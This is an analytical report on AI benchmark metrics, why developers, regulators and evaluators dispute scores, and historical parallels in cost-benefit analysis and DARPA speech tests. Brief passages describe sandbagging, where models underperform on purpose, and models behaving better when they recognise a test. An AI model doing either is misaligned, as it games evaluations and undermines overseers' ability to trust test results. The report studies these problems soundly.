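# Shared metrics of AI capability and safety among developers, regulators and outside evaluators

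## What the parties know, and why they doubt each other's tests

AI developers, regulators and outside evaluators all use metrics to describe what a system can do and how safely it behaves. A metric is a number, such as a pass rate or a length of time. Many metrics come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks now matter in law as well as in marketing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the provisions of the EU's AI Act that draw on them, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Companies and governments also rely partly on such tests for decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

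Two sides can use a metric to settle an argument only if both accept it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a document that executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026. They promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but such a promise doesn't establish whose results count when the auditor and the company disagree.

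### Who holds the evidence

Before a release, the developer controls the model and holds the training data and the logs of its own tests, which record each prompt, answer and action. The developer is therefore best placed to know what the model can do. But it also sells the model, wants a strong score on launch day, and has reason to fear a rival's higher score and a finding that delays the release.

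Developers choose which scores to publicize. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Some of this variation is reasonable, since models differ in purpose and new abilities need new tests. The count also covers press releases and company blogs rather than the longer technical documents, where the overlap may be greater. Still, a customer comparing two announcements will often find few scores on the same benchmarks.

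Regulators have to justify decisions to people who may lose by them, usually while knowing less about the model than its developer does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says public institutions must not dismiss harms because the data are incomplete, or claim more certainty than the data support. Regulators want tests that help them decide, and the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says better evaluation could bring "swifter, more confident policy decisions". They risk approving a dangerous model if they adopt a developer's preferred metric, but choosing a poor metric of their own could leave them with a rule they cannot defend.

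Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and can think of tests that a model's developers missed. They also have reputations to protect, so they have reason to be careful with both praise and alarm. But they depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for time to test them. A regulator may therefore wonder how freely they can speak, and a developer may wonder whether a hurried evaluator measured its model's best performance.

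Developers also doubt one another's tests, or at least have good reason to. A rival company has the skill to check a published score and knows from its own practice how much leeway a tester has, but it doesn't have the other company's logs. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) adds that benchmarks used to showcase a product to customers may discourage self-criticism, and that competition can make the score matter more than the insight it was meant to give.

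### One model, two honest scores

The parties can doubt each other's tests even when nobody cheats. For example, a developer might truthfully announce that its model solves 80% of the 200 programming tasks in a hypothetical benchmark, while an outside evaluator runs the same benchmark on the same model and truthfully reports 60%.

The evaluator used a plain harness. A harness, which some testers call a scaffold, is the software and settings through which a model gets the tasks, tools and retries of a test. The evaluator left the model's reasoning effort (how much it computes before answering) at the default, allowed one attempt per task, and counted a task as failed if the test environment crashed. It ran the whole benchmark four times, and the model solved 116, 118, 122 and 124 tasks, for an average of 120. The developer had built a harness around its own model and made other choices as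 well. Changing the evaluator's settings into the developer's, one at a time, closes the gap:

| Setting | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, default effort, one attempt | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Developer's own harness | 132 of 200 | 66% |
| Higher reasoning effort | 138 of 200 | 69% |
| Two attempts, and one success is enough | 152 of 200 | 76% |
| Ten tasks with crashed environments left out | 152 of 190 | 80% |

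The harness and the reasoning effort are part of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. The second attempt changes the scoring rule, and leaving out ten tasks changes the benchmark. The steps would have different sizes if taken in a different order. The developer measured what the model can do when it is used skillfully and given a second try, while the evaluator measured how it does under the same conditions as every other model. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a headline that gives only a percentage doesn't show which one was measured.

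Chance explains little of this gap. If the 200 tasks represent a larger set of similar tasks, the standard error of a 60% score is at most √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 53% to 67%, and 80% lies well outside it. If only these 200 tasks matter, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs, and more runs will shrink it towards zero. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger set "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so two parties could analyse the same logs correctly and still disagree about whether one model beats the other.

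Real tests vary in all of these ways. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares several software libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The libraries differ in the wording of the prompt and in the default temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's answers. One open model scored between 74% and 80% as Epoch varied these choices, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. Results can vary more in tests where a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. On one coding benchmark, changing only the harness moved a model's result by up to 15%. OpenAI once ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. Anthropic ran another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six resource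 configurations after finding that a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

The connection between the tester and the model can also introduce faults. Many evaluators reach a model through a cloud service, and Epoch found services that returned empty answers or cut long ones short. In one case the correct setting for reasoning effort never reached the host, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester who looked only at the final score might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

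The evidence is mixed on how often such differences produce a real dispute. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI obtained 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify the exact cause, because people who run benchmarks often do not report their prompts and temperatures. Yet in its later account of the same benchmark, Epoch found that developers' scores match independent runs, probably because modern reasoning models are less sensitive to the prompt on simple question-and-answer tests. The same probably does not hold for tests of agents.

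There is also no neutral way to set up a test that would end the argument. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends that testers always judge outputs by the same criteria, but that they decide whether to give every model the same prompt based on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. To counter excessive tuning, the guide recommends dividing the test items, adjusting prompts on one part and reporting results only from another. Epoch AI takes a different approach for its index, which combines many benchmarks. It uses each model's highest score across settings to capture the upper end of the model's ability.

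Scoring also requires judgement when a task has no single right answer. Testers then often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Epoch warns that the choice of judge can noticeably change the score. The International Network's guide recommends checking the judge against human graders on a representative sample. This helps, but a party that distrusts the score then has to trust the sample and the graders.

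### Doubts about the test itself

A test can be flawed even when two testers agree on every setting. The problem that outsiders find hardest to rule out is contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from its training data while appearing to work it out. The developer can search the training data for test items, but outsiders generally cannot, so they may suspect that a high score on a public benchmark reflects recall, and they cannot rule this out from the score alone.

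One defence is a held-out test set, whose items the organiser keeps secret from those it tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a current programme of this sort, still in its first phase. Organisations supply data that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party with common data and metrics. The first tasks concern quantum devices, human genetic variants and images of public safety events, not the dangers most debated in connection with frontier models. Secrecy also limits outside review, which can uncover errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Even so, Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of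 the benchmark in developers' announcements came after the review.

Benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate, which happens when top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument with a limited range. Very weak models fail nearly everything and very strong ones pass nearly everything, so differences show only in between. Within that range, a score is better for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them. A rise from 60% to 80% means that the model solved more of these particular tasks, not that it became a third more capable. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* makes this point about benchmarks that combine many kinds of task into one percentage.

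The deepest disagreement is usually over construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. Baack and colleagues examined five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning and found that mathematics made up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while chemistry and physics made up 90% of GPQA Diamond. A developer might call a high score evidence of general reasoning, and a sceptic might call it evidence of skill at hard science questions. Running the tests more times would narrow the error bars but would not settle which interpretation is right.

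### Capability metrics and safety metrics

A capability metric describes what a model can do. A safety metric describes how a model tends to behave, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how well a company carries out its own precautions. Capability doesn't determine safety, since a highly capable model can be well guarded and a weak one easy to misuse, so they need different tests. The programming benchmark above measures capability, a test of whether a model lies to its user measures behaviour, and an attempt to talk the model past its refusals tests its safeguards.

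People reasonably use capability metrics as evidence about safety, since a model that cannot find a software vulnerability is not much help to a hacker. People can therefore read a high hacking score as a selling point or as a warning. A developer that wants a high score for its product launch might prefer a low one if a high score would oblige it to add safeguards. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be made to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. They also cite research that found strong correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

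Tests of behaviour have a further weakness. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would elsewhere, though it cannot display an ability it lacks. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about this, and Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, agreed that results are little evidence of behaviour outside the test setting, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. A clean result is also weaker evidence than a bad one, since the testers may simply have had too little time or access to find a fault.

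### Four degrees of sharing

Parties can share a metric to different degrees, and much confusion comes from mistaking a small degree of agreement for a large one. This report uses its own scale of four degrees: the same name, the same procedure, the same interpretation and the same consequence.

Parties share a name when they cite a benchmark by the same title. This is the easiest kind of agreement to reach, since they may still be using different versions, harnesses and scoring rules, as the developer and the evaluator did when they got 80% and 60%. They share a procedure when they also agree on those components closely enough for one party to repeat the other's result within the stated uncertainty. The procedure may fix every prompt or allow each tester a set amount of effort to find the best one, but the parties must agree on which.

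Sharing an interpretation means agreeing on what the result shows. Developers can use the same benchmark without agreeing on this. LiveCodeBench's creators built it to test coding, and it was the third most popular benchmark in the 2025 collection, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or the work of agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

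Parties share a consequence when they agree that a given result calls for a given action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 70% of the invented programming tasks. The developer's figure of 80% would trigger the rule and the evaluator's 60% would not, so the evaluator's modest settings would favour the developer. If they agreed on a procedure, they would have one figure, but they could still disagree about whether 70% marks a real danger. A company could also accept that the danger is real and release the model anyway because it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating such judgements before release.

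The four degrees usually build on one another, but not always. For example, a legislature can base a duty on a number while the parties still dispute what the number means.

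## Sociological accounts of numbers as a substitute for trust

Developers, regulators and evaluators have good reasons to doubt one another's scores, yet they keep using scores to argue with one another. Historians and sociologists described the same habit in other fields long before anyone tested a language model. The best-known explanation comes from Theodore Porter, a historian of science at UCLA, in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter argued that government offices and professions took up calculation mostly under political pressure, because outsiders would not accept their judgement, rather than because it had worked so well in physics. Berman and Hirschman (2018) recall in *The Sociology of Quantification* that sociologists were still reluctant to study the subject ten years earlier, and that this has clearly changed.

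### Why officials with weak authority calculate

Porter's argument depends on what he means by "objective". *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), a short restatement of the book, uses the word to mean the opposite of "subjective" rather than in its common sense of "true". A finding is objective in this sense if it doesn't depend on who produced it. People can achieve this through what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules instead of personal judgement. The hope, Porter told an interviewer in Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number*, is that any two experts would arrive at the same result. Both could still be wrong, for example if they correctly applied the same bad formula.

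Groups whose members know one another can often do without such rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights the last chapter, on high-energy physicists. Their field is full of mathematics, but they rely heavily on what they know of each other as researchers when deciding whose results to believe. Strangers can't do this. An official who chooses which valley gets a dam has no personal standing with the people in the other valleys, who may well suspect favouritism or bribery if the official is unelected.

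A rule protects the official from the charge of bias. If the official applies the same formula to every valley, the losers have to attack the formula or show that someone misapplied it, which is harder than alleging bias. In exchange, the official gives up the freedom to make exceptions. Porter says the public lets economists work close to political decisions because it assumes the rules leave them little choice, a power he describes as "grounded in a presumption of impotence".

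A profession's heavy reliance on calculation can therefore be a sign of weakness. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and American accountants fell short of that definition. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost the argument, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Accountants would have used numbers anyway, since they deal with money, but distrust explains why they had to report figures in standard categories and keep their opinions out of the printed accounts.

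Fixed rules don't end the struggle between the parties, which Porter illustrates with income tax. If a government merely asked people to pay their fair share, they would plead hardship or point to their other services to society, so it writes a detailed code. Tax accountants then look for loopholes, the authority issues more regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in those. Still, hardly anyone would prefer to have a body of experts tell each citizen what to pay.

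### Engineers who took up the rule and actuaries who refused it

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and maintains waterways, is Porter's main example of an agency that gave up discretion. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book, outsiders in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so the engineers had little need to standardize their methods. In 1927, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), Congress told them to study all the major river basins, and the resulting reports put figures on some benefits and costs to discipline a growing programme. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then allowed the Corps to recommend a flood-control project for construction only if its benefits exceeded its estimated costs.

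An analyst calculates the ratio by adding up the benefits expected over the life of the project, discounting those of later years at an interest rate, and dividing by the costs, discounted the same way. Suppose a dam costs $10 million to build and brings in $500,000 of benefits a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those benefits are worth $12.9 million today and the ratio is 1.29. At 5%, they are worth $9.1 million and the ratio is 0.91. Both calculations are correct, so whether the dam passes depends on the rate the analyst uses.

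At first the engineers kept much of their freedom. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a critical history published by a campaign group, reports that in the 1940s the Corps still judged three projects justified with benefit-cost ratios between 0.53 and 0.82, citing the welfare of the communities or future development. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to justify a Maryland dam that it had earlier rejected. Within days the Corps raised the ratio from 0.37 to 1.5 by adding benefits for water supply, pollution and power generation downstream. Its rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, sometimes credited a dam with the value of the bread that bakers might make from wheat that farmers might grow on the irrigated land. One group of local enthusiasts estimated how many seagulls would live on a proposed reservoir, how many grasshoppers they would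 eat, and what the grain saved would be worth.

Powerful opponents made this freedom hard to keep. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism and complained that the Corps had ignored how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals for freight, sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps about its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. According to Porter, these opponents stopped few projects but forced the engineers to spell out their methods.

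Conflict inside the government did more. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive said that the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits should decide which agency got it. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods favoured different results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. The agencies had accepted a common criterion but had no common procedure for applying it, so the criterion only added a dispute over how to measure benefits.

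Officials eventually tried to write uniform methods for cost–benefit analysis, and economists increasingly took over from the engineers who had first practised it. Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) treats this history as one of bureaucratic technique as much as applied social science. Agreement was still hard to reach. An inter-agency committee spent four years on a report, published in 1950, that recommended valuing whatever a project used up at its market price. Critics answered that market prices can't be used to predict how people will use and value a thing in future. Lohmann argues that each attempt to establish a universal basis made the method more contested. That may be too harsh, since a written method at least lets opponents identify exactly what is wrong with it. In 1949 the Corps and Congress rejected a proposal for a "Board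 of Impartial Analysis", which would have relied on named people instead of a list of rules.

Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks and premiums, faced a similar demand in Victorian Britain and rejected it. Some insurers were collecting premiums for years and then failing before they paid out. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted to know how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms told the committee that soundness depended on judgement and discretion, and that uniform rules might simply produce "uniform errors", according to a passage from Porter quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). About a decade earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee that a government actuary would probably be a clever mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. The actuaries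 also argued that too much openness could alarm the public needlessly, as the review in Issues in Science and Technology notes, and they proposed private understandings with the government instead.

The actuaries had a commercial interest in this answer. They worked for established companies, and a public test of soundness might have embarrassed some of those companies or helped newer ones. But their technical point was also reasonable, because an insurer's strength depends on the lives it has insured and the quality of its investments, and a single formula can miss both.

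British actuaries kept their judgement from being turned into rules, while American accountants failed to. In a 1999 review essay, Rob Hagendijk treats explaining such differences as a recurring question in Porter's book. The answer has to do with the profession's standing and the political order around it. French state engineers, an elite corps at the centre of a centralized state, also resisted turning their judgement into rules. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, worked in a system where Congress, the president and rival agencies could all challenge it in public.

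This explanation can become circular. If historians judge a profession strong because it kept its discretion, they can't then use its strength to explain why it did. They need separate evidence, such as where its members trained or who could overrule them, and Porter supplies some of it. Mixed cases are harder for him to explain. Doctors kept their own judgement in diagnosis, but regulators imposed objective measures for testing drugs, so the same profession was strong in one area and weak in another.

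### What happens to the things people measure

Porter explains why people adopt a rule, while other scholars have looked at what the rule does to the things it measures. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) study commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity. The British government attempted this on a large scale in 1968. Local opposition had defeated its first choice of site for a new London airport, so it appointed a commission under Justice Roskill, which relied largely on cost-benefit analysis. By Lohmann's account, the contending parties all accepted the premises until they saw the results. The analysts had valued a Norman church at £50,000, the amount of its fire insurance, and a human life at £9,300. The figures attracted ridicule, and the government easily ignored the commission's 1971 recommendation.

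Some people think valuing a thing properly includes refusing to price it. Espeland studied the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, where Yavapai residents would not treat their land as something money could replace. Economists can reply that governments trade lives against money whether or not they write down the rate. Lohmann cites an estimate that existing US regulations implied values between $70,000 and $132 million per life saved. He offers this as evidence that the method fails, but a defender could use it to argue for a single explicit figure, since moving money from the rules that spend the most per life saved to those that spend the least would save more people.

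Measurement also changes behaviour, which sociologists call reactivity. Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, interviewed people at American law schools about the rankings in the magazine U.S. News. Schools spent scholarship money on applicants with high test scores, and some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count. Some temporarily hired their own graduates to raise the employment rate. The rankings could also be self-confirming, because the academics and lawyers who answered the magazine's reputation survey knew little about most schools and could fall back on the previous year's list.

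However, a school that improves its careers office to rise in the ranking is doing what a reasonable ranking should encourage, not gaming it. Law schools also faced rising costs and competition for students, so interviews alone cannot show how much of the change the rankings caused. The part-time transfers are stronger evidence, since they make little sense except as a response to how the magazine counted.

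In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that British auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. A university department facing a teaching inspection might produce course documents and meeting minutes, because an inspector can check those in an afternoon. The department can then pass without teaching any better. Power called such checks rituals of verification. The description probably fits some audits much better than others. Inspectors do find missing money and falsified records, and paperwork may also deter faults. Because deterred faults can't be observed, measuring how much of the exercise is ritual would require comparing audited organisations with similar unaudited ones.

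Porter noticed a related weakness in company audits. Accountants find it awkward to announce that a client with a healthy-looking balance sheet is close to bankruptcy, and investors may sue over a favourable opinion that turns out wrong. Certifying that the accounts follow the standard categories is safer. Outside evaluators of AI who depend on developers for access have similar reasons to report a score without giving their opinion of the company.

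Numbers can also help people work together when they disagree about the purpose of the work. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) introduced the term boundary object for a thing that several groups use together but interpret differently. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence on how environments shape species, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted payment. All of them could cooperate over specimens and standard forms that recorded where and when a collector had caught an animal. Other scholars later used the term so loosely that Star (2010) wrote *This is Not a Boundary Object* to complain. People interpret almost everything in more than one way, so the term is informative only where groups actually rely on a shared form or routine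 to work together. It also can't be used to predict when different interpretations will lead to conflict.

In *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières argued that people must agree on conventions of classification before they can count anything. Under the International Labour Organization's definition of unemployment, for example, a person who did one hour of paid work in the survey week has a job, whereas a benefits office may count the same person as a claimant. Both counts can be correct even though their totals differ. If every statistic rests on convention, though, it is hard to see how a critic could call one wrong. Desrosières accepted that a convention can create something solid enough to act on, but his readers have noticed a tension between his defence of attacks on official categories and his desire for categories that last.

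Attempts to agree on conventions often fail. In 1867 the French inspector-general of asylum services published tables meant to standardize medical statistics. According to Florin and Porter, asylum doctors objected that their institutions and categories were too different to merge, and the Franco-Prussian War ended the project in 1870. The doctors already had plenty of numbers, but they objected to giving up local categories for the sake of comparison.

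### The case that numbers spread because they work

A plainer explanation is that people adopt numbers because numbers are accurate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. On this evidence, the Victorian actuaries may have overrated their own judgment, and a regulator who imposes a rule may simply be making better decisions.

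Meehl's comparison requires an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a released prisoner offends again. The dam forecasts covered 50 or 100 years, and the engineers had retired by the time anyone could check them. In AI testing, people can come to trust a coding score through its record, because a tester can see whether a program runs. But a score meant to predict whether a model will help cause a rare disaster has almost no record, so its acceptance has to rest on something other than demonstrated accuracy.

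Coordination is another reason to share a measure, and it doesn't require distrust. Timmermans and Epstein (2010), in *World of Standards*, describe standards as attempts to make the world equivalent across cultures, time and geography. Scientists in the late nineteenth century argued fiercely over the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, but they tacitly assumed that somebody's standard would prevail or they would compromise. They all wanted results that other laboratories could use. The British largely won, which according to Porter gave British electrical manufacturers an advantage. A common unit can therefore benefit everyone but one party most, which gives rivals a reason to hold out for their own.

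The Corps tightened its methods after railroads and rival agencies attacked them, and the accountants standardized under threat from a regulator. Both cases fit Porter's explanation better than the accuracy explanation, which predicts that the experts who understood a method best would adopt it first and voluntarily. The ohm fits the coordination explanation. Distrust seems most important where a number is used to allocate money or permission among people who can't check the result themselves, as in much of AI regulation.

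### What scholars have found about AI benchmarks

Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, tell a history of AI research that resembles Porter's. Until the late 1980s, researchers and funders judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement. The results disappointed funders, and funding fell sharply. The US government then steered the field towards measurable gains on set tasks, including speech recognition tests run for its defence research agency, DARPA. Koch and Peterson, who draw on interviews and computational analysis, credit benchmarking with giving clear signals of progress and making it easy for newcomers to contribute, but blame it for a "monoculture" in which researchers had little reason to explore anything except larger models. The claim that benchmarking caused the monoculture is harder to establish, because larger models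 also worked, and the field might have converged on them under any system of evaluation.

In *AI as a Sport* (2024), Will Orr and Edward Kang trace the sharing of data sets back to the 1960s, when the engineer W. H. Highleyman gave other researchers a set of handwritten characters on which they could compare their methods. Orr and Kang follow the practice through the government programmes of the 1980s to the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a better prediction of film ratings, and they argue that competition gradually became the way the field establishes what it knows. Highleyman's data set is hard to explain by distrust alone. His colleagues needed common data to compare their methods, much as electricians needed the ohm to compare their measurements, and he was not defending himself against hostile outsiders.

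Gabriel Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) argues that testing arrangements help to construct the capabilities they seem to reveal. Someone has to decide that repairing 200 pieces of software adds up to an ability called "coding", and which tools the model may use. Developers make the same kind of decision when they present one coding benchmark under several headings. Taken literally, though, Grill's claim seems too strong, since a model either repairs a piece of software or fails to.

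In their interdisciplinary review of about 100 studies from the preceding ten years, Eriksson and colleagues trace many faults to incentives, including commercial pressure to claim the best result, and treat gaming as a systemic problem rather than a series of lapses. Because they collected studies that discuss shortcomings, their review is useful for learning what can go wrong but is poor evidence of how often it does.

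Evidence about how people use the scores is thinner. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy, Anka Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. The interviewees generally took a score as a signal of how models compare. Academics mostly considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, whereas people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. Some said a benchmark's goals were vague or far from real use. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but they show one number serving different groups in different ways, much as the museum's forms did.

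The flaws in popular AI benchmarks are evidence against the view that benchmarks spread because they are good instruments. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 recommended practices, from design and documentation to maintenance. It found that quality varied widely and that commonly used benchmarks had significant problems. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results, and most did not make them easy to replicate. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects that developers cited for years, did poorly.

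This weakens the idea that quality alone made the tests popular, without refuting it. The 46 practices mostly concern how people build and document a benchmark, and a carelessly documented test may still rank models correctly. Convenience may explain more of the tests' popularity, because once several developers have reported a score, the next one has a reason to report it too, even if the test is flawed. But that incentive is evidently weak for most benchmarks, since developers' announcements overlapped so little in Baack and colleagues' count.

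### Four expectations for AI metrics

The four expectations below are this report's inferences from the older cases. None of these scholars proposed them, and the AI cases could contradict any of them.

Institutions with weak authority favour fixed rules. A regulator that can't inspect a model closely, and that a company may take to court, can be expected to prefer a quantity it can look up over an expert opinion it would have to defend. A developer whose judgement others still respect would probably argue, like the actuaries, that no rule can capture the matter. Government AI institutes that lack legal powers would probably put much of their effort into published procedures. A weak body that openly relied on its own discretion, and got its way for years, would be evidence against these predictions.

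Once the parties accept that a score matters, their disputes move to the test conditions. Attacking measurement in general gains them little, and they do better to question the harness, the number of attempts or the choice of tasks. The railroads did this when they questioned the Corps's interest rates. The older cases would be a poor guide if the parties accepted each other's test conditions and argued only about whether to measure at all.

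Organizations adapt to being measured, so developers will probably train for the tests that customers and officials watch. They will probably pay special attention to results near a threshold, where a small change in the score has a large effect. Some of this work will improve the models and some will improve only the scores, and a held-out test set can help to distinguish the two. If gains on the watched test regularly carried over in full to the held-out set, adaptation would be harmless and perhaps even the purpose of the testing.

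Parties can share a number without agreeing on what it means. One can interpret a high hacking score as a selling point and another as a warning, until someone has to act on one interpretation over the other. Trouble should come when people start using the number to decide something, as happened on the Kings River. If a measure acquired legal or commercial consequences without any new dispute over its meaning, that would be evidence that the parties had agreed on more than the number.

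## Speech recognition tests run for DARPA

In the late 1980s, American speech laboratories mostly accepted a common way of measuring their systems' performance, although they were competing for money and reputation. DARPA had them run their systems on the same recordings, and a government bureau with no system of its own supplied the test and the scoring rule.

### Pierce's criticism and the loss of funding

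DARPA adopted these tests partly because of a critic, John R. Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In 1966 he chaired a committee that advised the US government to fund machine translation only for realistic and fairly short-range goals. Three years later he published a much ruder letter about speech recognition. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises its main argument, which is that people hear only a little of what others say and guess the rest. This is why a native speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine could not recognise speech in general unless it had about as much intelligence and knowledge of the language as a native speaker.

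Pierce also thought the researchers typically built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything reliable from them. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He accepted that systems could recognise about 95% of words with a small vocabulary and few speakers, but he saw no economic use for them, and he accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit.

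Researchers would have struggled to refute him. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" in the late 1970s, when Kenneth Church was a graduate student. If a laboratory tested its system on its own recordings and announced that it got 95% of words right, readers could not tell whether the system was better than others or the sentences were easier.

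Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, it resumed only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese company NTT. US government funding for speech recognition and machine translation dried up from about 1975 until 1986. People in the field usually blame Pierce for this too, but his letter can't be the whole explanation. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, describes a government speech programme that began in 1971, two years after the letter, and ran until 1976. That programme had a numerical target, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the funding going.

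### How a round of tests worked

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, got the funding restarted in 1986. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, he proposed stricter evaluation to overcome funders' reluctance, and he judged his programme by how well systems did on shared data. Church and Hestness think DARPA could not have funded any other kind of programme then, at least in America. This fits Porter's argument about distrust, since Wayne had to persuade people in government who had heard the field's promises before.

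The idea was unpopular at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought measuring an impossible task would not make it possible, and some speech researchers felt they were back in first grade, told what to do and then tested over and over.

*From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes the arrangement as a "common task", in which researchers share training data and a formal metric and compete openly to compare their approaches. The statistician Donoho (2017) credits Liberman with the name Common Task Framework and considers the method a crucial but underappreciated part of the success of predictive modelling. The method also needs a referee, and for speech Wayne turned to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988.

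The first round took place in early 1987 and used Texas Instruments' recordings of people reading queries and commands aloud. The bureau gave a large part of these recordings to Carnegie Mellon University and to BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, to develop and train their systems. It kept another part back for the test and sent it to them only in the last week of February. They then had to run their systems on the new sentences before the programme's meeting in March.

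For the June 1988 round, the bureau chose sentences it had not used in a test before and sent them to several laboratories with a standard scoring program. Pallett (1989), who led the work at NIST, names BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the research institute SRI as entrants in the early tests. By October 1989, NIST no longer depended on the laboratories for scoring. BBN submitted the word strings its system had recognised, and NIST could run them through the standard software.

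In the June 1990 round, NIST increased the test from 300 sentences to 480 and scored the results it had received by 21 June. A workshop for the whole programme opened three days later. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) reported the results in the workshop's proceedings, so DARPA, the competitors and anyone else who read them could see how each competitor had done.

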